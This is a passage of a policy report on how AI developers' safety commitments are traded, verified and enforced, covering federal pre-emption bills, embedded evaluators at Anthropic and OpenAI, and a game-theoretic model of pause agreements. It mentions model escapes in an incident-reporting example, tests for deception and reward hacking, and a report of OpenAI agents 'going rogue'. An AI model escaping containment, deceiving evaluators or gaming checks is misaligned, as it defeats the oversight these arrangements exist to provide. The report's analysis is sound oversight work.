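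Meta refused the European code and signed the White House Accord fourteen months later. The company may have changed its mind about safety commitments, since it had by then disclosed a testing incident of its own. It is at least as likely that Meta was comparing the burdens of the two agreements, because only the code has a regulator to enforce it.

### Safety duties in exchange for state powers

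Congress has no AI Act to build on, so it has to find the votes to create the duties. It can offer developers pre-emption, under which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies would get one national rulebook, and in return would accept audits, incident reports or limits on what they can release. Unlike the issue linkage between labs, this trade would give up a power that belongs to neither side, the states' power to make their own rules.

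The proposals have differed mainly in how much they ask developers to pay.

| Proposal | What developers would get | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in Trump's tax bill, 2025 | No state AI regulation for ten years | Nothing |
| Hyperdimensional's model bill, 2025 | No new state laws of certain kinds for three years | Public disclosure of safety practices and of how models should behave |
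| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Pre-emption of some state laws | A duty of care and broad new liability |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Pre-emption of state AI laws | A "minimally burdensome" national standard, with no new regulator |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | No state laws on building AI for three years | Safety plans, outside audits every six months, fines |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | A duty of care; the government could block unsafe models |
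| FRONTIER Act as Trahan described it, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports |

The bargain in the first row failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the freeze. Amodei had also opposed the freeze. In CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he called it "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* then proposed a much smaller exchange that would leave existing liability law unchanged and would not regulate how companies build their models.

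The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was the first in this series to attach substantial safety duties to the freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have full access to a large developer's records, staff and systems, and each violation could cost $1 million per day. States could still regulate how people use AI. The freeze and the audits would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them. The joint expiry protects the exchange because neither side can keep its half after the other's lapses, but it doesn't help a state that sees a new danger in the second year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption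 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary that replaced this clause with "floor preemption", which lets more protective state laws stand. Her office has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

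Changing the federal law from a ceiling to a floor takes away most of what developers were going to receive. Suppose federal law requires an audit every twelve months and California requires one every six. If federal law is a ceiling, every company can follow the twelve-month rule. If it is a floor, a company that sells in California has to follow the six-month rule, and since it probably trains one model for the whole country, that rule applies to the model everywhere.

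Suppose, for illustration, that state laws cost a developer $40 million a year and the federal duties would cost $30 million. A ceiling that removes the whole $40 million leaves the developer $10 million better off, so the developer supports the bill. A floor that removes only $10 million leaves the developer $20 million worse off, and it will lobby against the bill unless Congress offers something else. The industry uses an estimate from the trade group CCIA that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of displacing a few rules on frontier models.

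### What Amodei would not trade

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom summarise them. Anthropic has taken a first step towards most of them on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments of internal training and use as well as of release | Has begun assessing internal training and use |
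| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block unsafe models | Already tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Trying a wait of 14 days |
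| Pacing | Power to stop training or use when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up | Delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks |

The essay does not offer pre-emption in exchange for these duties. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Those qualifications leave room for some pre-emption, but much less than Anthropic would have accepted in June. The company's June position, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was an offer to accept pre-emption only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework and the pre-emption was "surgical", covering only the safety functions in that law. Anthropic's draft bill drew criticism in October, before the essay appeared, and its effect on state laws was among the main complaints.

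He also refuses to trade away liability. Companies would still have to pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, and complying with the new law would not be a defence. Liability gives companies a financial reason to take precautions that the law doesn't require. Suppose one such precaution costs $100 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by 2 percentage points. A company that would have to pay for the accident would save $200 million in expected damages, so it would buy the precaution. If compliance protected it from lawsuits, it would save nothing and have no financial reason to buy the precaution. A self-interested company would then do no more than the law requires.

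Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and he is right about the largest accidents, where the damage can cost more than everything the company responsible owns. thezvi agrees with him on both state powers and liability.

Amodei does link safety duties to export controls. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. A larger American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. For legislators who fear China more than they fear AI, export controls may be a better inducement than pre-emption, and they take no power from the states.

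### The other parties' positions

OpenAI has moved towards binding rules from a different starting point. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from burdensome state laws as part of a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In its June 2026 proposal, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government can do what no company can, because it has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing. This is a good reason for federal experts to test models, but not for stopping a state from asking for more. The timing of the proposal was useful to OpenAI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it was published a day after a White House order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared. By September Altman was welcoming a federal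 framework and saying that companies need not wait for one.

The White House wants pre-emption with few duties attached. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the administration's March framework as overriding state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. The administration has also tried to obtain pre-emption without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to displace state law this way. But Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase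 State AI* (2026). If states give way under pressure, developers have less reason to accept duties from Congress in exchange for pre-emption.

Senate negotiators from both parties worked on the largest exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. By 10 September, the parties were already disagreeing about how far to go on safety (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stalled by the day Trump announced the accord, according to a report published that morning (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

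Some members of Congress want to add liability instead of removing it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, combines partial pre-emption with claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and lets states adopt more protective laws (Stone (2026), *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Developers might well prefer the existing state laws to partial pre-emption on those terms. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework helps consumers and industry only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

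Even people who would accept some pre-emption disagree about which powers the states should give up. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, because catastrophic harms such as a pathogen can cross state lines. thezvi would do nearly the reverse, allowing pre-emption on labelling, deepfakes and child safety but not on frontier models, because he wants states to be able to act where he thinks a weak federal law would do the most damage. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would satisfy both of them on frontier risks but would not satisfy the industry on any issue.

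Neither party can pass its preferred version alone. From January, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Trump can therefore insist on some pre-emption. But the Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and each new state law makes pre-emption worth more to the companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

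### Terms that burden rivals

Two critics with little else in common say Anthropic writes rules for its own benefit. Sacks accuses the company of regulatory capture, citing the compute threshold he says it wants. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals all help Anthropic, which was already winning the race. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that the company will revise the proposals if they get in its way.

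Sacks and Karpf draw opposite conclusions. Sacks praised the accord, under which companies police themselves. Karpf thinks self-policing is the problem, and points out that the government requires the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent. If leading companies do bend rules to suit themselves, the accord should worry Sacks more than a statute would, because it lets each company write its own controls.

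All five principles bind the companies that wrote them, which is the usual defence of the terms, but a company can still gain from a rule that costs it money. If a duty costs every developer $50 million and drives out a competitor whose customers are worth $80 million to the company that wrote the rule, that company comes out $30 million ahead. Flat compliance costs and flat penalties, such as the June draft's $1 million a day, also fall hardest on the smallest companies they cover.

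A better test is who would bear the extra cost of each term. Anthropic already assesses its internal models and works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring both would mostly add to other companies' costs. Karpf's charge fits these two requirements well. Export controls also cost Anthropic little, while Nvidia would lose sales and Chinese developers would lose access to chips.

The waiting period, by contrast, would burden a leader more than a company that is catching up, because it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. A legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 46 to 76 days to the wait that Anthropic has chosen for itself. Keeping liability and stricter state laws is also an odd choice for a company that wants to entrench itself, because both expose a large seller of AI models to claims and duties that it could have asked Congress to remove.

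The bills' size limits also address part of Sacks's complaint, because they would exempt most start-ups. The June draft would bind only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, which is between the two figures he contrasts.

Karpf's warning that Anthropic will revise its proposals has some support, since the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause. A statute would guard against such revisions better than any voluntary step, because a company can't amend it alone, but a company could still comply in form only. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's disclosure law and kept its main safety policy as a separate document, and he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. The June draft has the same weakness, because its auditors would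 check each developer against a safety plan the developer wrote itself.

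## Verification and enforcement

An auditor's finding of a breach changes little unless someone rules on it and the company loses something as a result. Enforcement has four stages, all of them necessary: the conduct leaves evidence, an observer finds it, a judge decides whether the conduct broke the agreement, and the company loses more from the breach than it gained.

Suppose a lab could gain $100 million by using a new model to develop its successor during a waiting period, and the penalty for this is $500 million. If evaluators have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, and the judge then has a 50 per cent chance of ruling against the lab, the expected penalty is $125 million and the lab is financially better off complying. Now suppose the lab has bargained for narrower evaluator access, so the chance of noticing is only 20 per cent. The expected penalty falls to $50 million and the lab is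 better off cheating, even though the waiting period and the penalty are the same.

### Access and incident reports

A concession on access therefore weakens every other clause, which is a good reason to make access non-negotiable. The table pairs some promises discussed earlier with the evidence an observer would need to verify them. The pairings are this report's own analysis and do not come from any agreement.

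| Promise | What an observer has to see |
|---|---|
| An employee approves every training run | Approval records, and the employees who gave the approvals |
| A limit on perplexity | The base model, tested on text it was not trained on |
| A waiting period | The date training ended, and logs of what the model worked on afterwards |
| A pause in training | The use of computing power in all the lab's data centres |
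| Containment of dangerous models | Security logs and prompt reports of incidents |

Incident reports need common rules because honest reporting makes a lab look bad. Suppose models escape ten times in a year at lab A and ten times at lab B. A reports all ten escapes and B reports two, so B appears five times as safe. If customers or regulators respond to the numbers, A will soon report less. The parties need one definition of an incident and one deadline for reporting it. They also need a minimum standard of internal monitoring, because a deadline that runs from the day of discovery favours a lab that doesn't look for incidents.

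Governments could monitor chips, which are harder to hide than records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored facilities. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Companies have no intelligence agencies and can't impose trade sanctions, so an agreement among them depends much more on what each one lets outsiders see.

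### The record of earlier pledges

Researchers have mostly had to judge past promises from outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories against a rubric based on the eight White House pledges, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

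The Seoul commitments gave companies a simpler task, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, by METR's count, 60 per cent of the signatories had published one, and only 45 per cent had included the required capability thresholds. These figures don't measure whether any company followed its framework.

Companies also report on their own compliance. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* matches the company's practices to the pledges it has signed and cites an accredited certificate for its AI management system. The certificate is outside evidence that Anthropic has a system for managing risk, but it does not show that the company kept a particular promise about a particular model.

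Scores based on public disclosures don't separate what companies do from what they publish. Suppose a rubric lists ten measures. Lab A carries out all ten but publishes evidence of only five, while lab B carries out five and publishes evidence of all five. Both score 50 per cent. Lab C claims to carry out all ten and scores 100 per cent if the scorers accept its claim without evidence.

The low marks for protecting weights are especially hard to interpret, because a company may keep its defences secret from thieves. A zero could mean weak security or good security that outsiders can't confirm. A high score also doesn't show that a pledge changed anything, since a company may have planned the same measures before it signed. An outsider has to see the company's records and talk to its staff to settle such questions.

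### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". But the details proved difficult to negotiate. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

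On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the company, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

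OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each on different terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was intended). Goodfire will use its own tools to monitor training runs.

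| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved |
| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Apollo: anything OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI redacts confidential information; evaluators may disclose that major redactions were made |

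OpenAI's publication terms are the standard practice it described to Reuters in October. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports the limits on access. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

The rule on contact with staff may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knows that a team broke a waiting period therefore can't tell Apollo the details without OpenAI learning that she approached the assessors, so she will probably say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal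 Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord. That claim is plausible because the accord sets no level of access. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can report that it kept the easier one. A joint text could prevent this by stating which earlier promises it replaces.

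Anthropic's terms also have gaps. Evaluators cannot examine model architecture, although it may affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning, and OpenAI wants the first shared limit to depend on that ability. The number of evaluators is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents.

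Evaluators who can read only some of a lab's records are more likely to detect a long breach than a short one. Suppose six evaluators can read a random 5 per cent of the relevant records. If a breach leaves evidence in one record, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If a lab breaks its waiting period on 20 days and leaves evidence in one record each day, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of those records. Six evaluators could therefore deter a long breach of a waiting period but would probably miss a single unsafe experiment.

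AI can help investigators review more material, with some loss of reliability. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

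### Trade secrets and money

The labs fear that embedded evaluators will leak secrets to rivals, and this fear has some basis. METR (2026) reported a sustained attack on its systems in May by hackers who seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, though by default the queries reached only public data.

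Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets but make a joint agreement harder to verify. Engineers are less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and if no evaluator may see both labs, none can tell whether "we waited 30 days" means the same thing at each. One evaluating organisation could send a separate team to each lab and let the teams compare only the definitions and dates that the agreement covers.

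Evaluators can also depend on developers for money or access. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the company, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the examples of holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. These can matter more to an evaluator than a fee, because it can't do the work without them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

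OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on site. This grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but were unusually open in saying that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment in drafting and redacting the report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, while others had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI labs could likewise pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign their evaluators.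 There are far fewer qualified evaluators of frontier models than pollution auditors, so the assignments could not be very random, but labs would no longer be able to replace evaluators who criticized them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. US national banks also pay fees that fund their supervisor, so payment is not the main difference. A bank can't refuse the examiners, choose them or limit them to a list of approved employees, and their agency can order it to change. But most of what bank examiners find stays confidential, whereas METR may publish. Embedded evaluators can therefore inform the public better, but they cannot make a company act.

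Even examiners with legal powers can fail to use them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but not made it fix them in time.

### Who decides that a lab broke its promise

AI companies mostly judge their own compliance. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR criticised, among other things, the report's reliance on a small survey of how people used the model. The review is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding, but no agreement required Anthropic to respond, to repeat the analysis or to stop anything until it had done so.

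A joint agreement could let the other parties judge whether one of them has breached it. They have the expertise, and OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's AI, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. But a party gains when a competitor has to stop, which gives it a reason to find a breach. It may also want to overlook a breach that it plans to copy.

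Evaluators have no such commercial interest, but they should probably not be the final judges either. Suppose they conduct 100 reviews, five of which involve a real breach. They catch 90 per cent of the real breaches and wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of the other reviews. On average they will report 4.5 real breaches and 4.75 false ones, so more than half of the breaches they report will be false. A panel that hears the lab's answer before any penalty applies could correct many of these errors. An evaluator that does not decide penalties may also find it easier to report bad news to a lab whose cooperation it needs.

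As soon as the evaluators report a breach, the lab should still have to take precautions that are easy to carry out and reverse. If it could wait until the panel ruled, it would have a reason to prolong the hearing.

### Gan's agreement clock

How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how quickly the other parties can respond to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this for two governments, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause frontier AI. Both are supposed to stop improving their systems, but either might secretly continue.

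The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's research closes 2 units a month, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of whatever remains. The follower starts by gaining 12 units a month, but when the gap is down to 20 it gains only 4. A follower that is six months behind can therefore need more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. If *a* is the speed of its own research, *δ* the share that diffusion closes each month and *G* the gap at the start, and *a* stays constant, catching up takes

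(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The leader has those 12 months to discover a secret advance and respond to it.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. When a country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by staying paused.

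Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in time. A cheater can expect 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Once *q* reaches about 32 per cent, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month and the window is *w* months, then *q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window needs more monitoring.

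The countries also have to be willing to pay for it. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Gan's condition for cooperation is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Here,

0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556, so *w* must be at least 6.89 months.

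In general, with *C* for the payoff when both pause, *R* when both race, *T* for a successful secret advance and *η* for the cost of one unit of monitoring, the condition is

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

If the countries differ, the larger left-hand side must not exceed the smaller right-hand side.

The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies, because both countries keep adding computing power and a programme that begins later runs faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Once it falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed costs more than the countries will pay.

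| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 6.89 | 10.9 |
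| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more rewarding. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the payoff of cooperating to 2.6. The countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

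Halving the monitoring cost is enough to reach 31.8 months, and adding matched safety research would not extend that figure. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and at month 31.8 the time remaining equals the time the follower needs to catch up. A breakout after that would not succeed before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies.

All of these dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control, which largely determine the payoffs. The size of the lead and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the main example, the leader's own opportunity to cheat stays fixed at 12 months. If it also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4. In the model, findings are always true and overtaking the paused leader is decisive, even though the leader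 still reaches the final stage of AI first in the main example. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with the scenario's, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, which would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The agreement works because cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds. Even when the condition holds, both countries may race anyway, because racing remains an equilibrium.

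Gan models countries, but some of the reasoning applies to companies. Leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which puts them closer to the table's last row than to its first. But embedded evaluators may be much cheaper than searching a foreign country for hidden data centres. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not what each side loses by revealing secrets, which is what the labs have worried about most. If leaks doubled the total cost of monitoring in Gan's example, no agreement would start. Protecting legitimate secrets therefore helps make verification affordable, as long as the protection doesn't hide the evidence.

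### What a breach can cost

The countries Gan describes can sanction each other only by starting to race again. Companies have other sanctions, but few apply directly to a promise made jointly with rivals.

| Sanction | Who can use it | Can it reach a broken joint promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | Customers, staff, investors, voters | Yes, if they learn of the breach and care |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | The other parties | Yes, though it may increase the danger |
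| Contract remedies | The other parties, or anyone the contract gives a right to sue | Only if the promise is a lawful contract |
| Deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and states | Only if the company misled people |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Only if the promise is in the company's own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | Only where the breach also involves false statements or missing reports |
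| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Only where the promise overlaps with a duty under the Act |

Reputation is the broadest of these sanctions and the hardest to measure. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and that November it raised $81 billion on the stock market. The broken promise evidently did not deter investors, though nobody knows how much the company would have raised if it had kept the pledge.

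Reciprocal withdrawal suits some promises much better than others. If one lab stops contributing to a research fund, the others can stop too, and the labs bear most of the loss themselves. With containment, retaliating in kind increases the danger. In the earlier example of five labs, relaxing one lab's containment raised the yearly chance of a failure from 4.9 to 13.5 per cent. If the other four retaliated by relaxing theirs to the same level, the chance would reach 41 per cent. The parties should therefore punish a breach of containment by suspending a tradable term, such as shared test results or help with costs, because they can do so without endangering outsiders.

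A contract would let one lab sue another, but pledges like the Seoul text create no contract between the companies. Even with a contract, a lab that sued would have to prove its own loss, and most of the harm from a broken safety promise falls on people who never signed. The parties could give a public body the right to sue, or agree in advance on the damages for a breach. US courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss but not if it is meant to punish, so they might reject a very large one. Courts will also refuse to enforce the contract if the promise breaks competition law.

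Under deception law, the FTC can act against a company that tells customers it has paused training while training continues. If the company is listed, as Anthropic is, investors who relied on the false statement could also sue. But a company that announces it is ending the pause may not have deceived anyone, even though it has broken its promise. Financial penalties can also take years. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and bound it to an order in 2012, but the $5 billion penalty came only in 2019, for violating that order.

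States are also going to court over AI incidents. California sued OpenAI after the company's agents repeatedly went rogue, according to a headline in Head Topics' *OpenAI Third Party Evaluator Program Falls Short of Promises*. Attacks on other people's computers are more familiar grounds for a state lawsuit than a company's broken promise to a competitor.

Statutes avoid some of these difficulties because the duties they impose don't depend on what the companies agreed. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a pause cost a lab $2 billion,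 that would be two thousand times the maximum California fine for one violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion if it earns $50 billion, but only for breaches of the AI Act. Illinois' SB 315, or any other state law, can support a joint promise only if it penalises a company for breaking its own published commitments, not just for failing to publish and report.

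SB 53 lets California's attorney general fine a lab for breaking its own safety framework, which gives labs a way to make a joint promise enforceable without suing one another. Each lab could add the same clause, such as a 30-day waiting period, to its framework. The fines would be small, however, and identical clauses adopted together would still be evidence of an agreement under competition law. The clause would also have to appear in the framework itself. The attorney general's power to enforce the framework would not cover a promise that appeared only in Anthropic's separate safety policy, for example.

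## Revision, opt-outs and exit

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them change those frameworks without anyone's consent. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A lab that had adopted a 30-day waiting period could therefore delete it and explain why up to 30 days later. An agreement among several labs needs tighter rules, which should depend on the kind of change a party wants to make.

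The table separates five kinds of change. No existing AI agreement divides them this way, and the entries are suggested defaults.

| Change | Example | Who decides | Notice | Are the other parties released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a number | A test threshold moves from 50 to 45 | A standing body, within agreed limits | Weeks to tighten, months to loosen | No, the new number binds everyone |
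| Amending a duty | A pause no longer covers research | All parties, or a large majority | Months | Everyone moves to the new duty together |
| One party's opt-out | A lab joins but rejects one clause | That lab, if the text allows it | Before it joins | Only from that clause, and only towards that lab |
| Temporary escape | A lab cuts a wait short in an emergency | The lab, with an outsider's confirmation | Little or none | No, but the lab owes them something |
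| Withdrawal | A lab leaves | That lab | A fixed period | Only if the text provides for it |

As with capability thresholds, a large enough change in a number can make the duty attached to it meaningless. The parties can prevent this by letting the standing body set the number only between, say, 40 and 60, and treating any value outside that range as an amendment. They also need to limit how often a lab can use an escape, because a lab that uses a 30-day escape twelve times a year has in effect withdrawn without notice.

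The Seoul text lets each company's approach "evolve" and sets no such limits. Company policies often have none either, as the history of Anthropic's pause pledge shows.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

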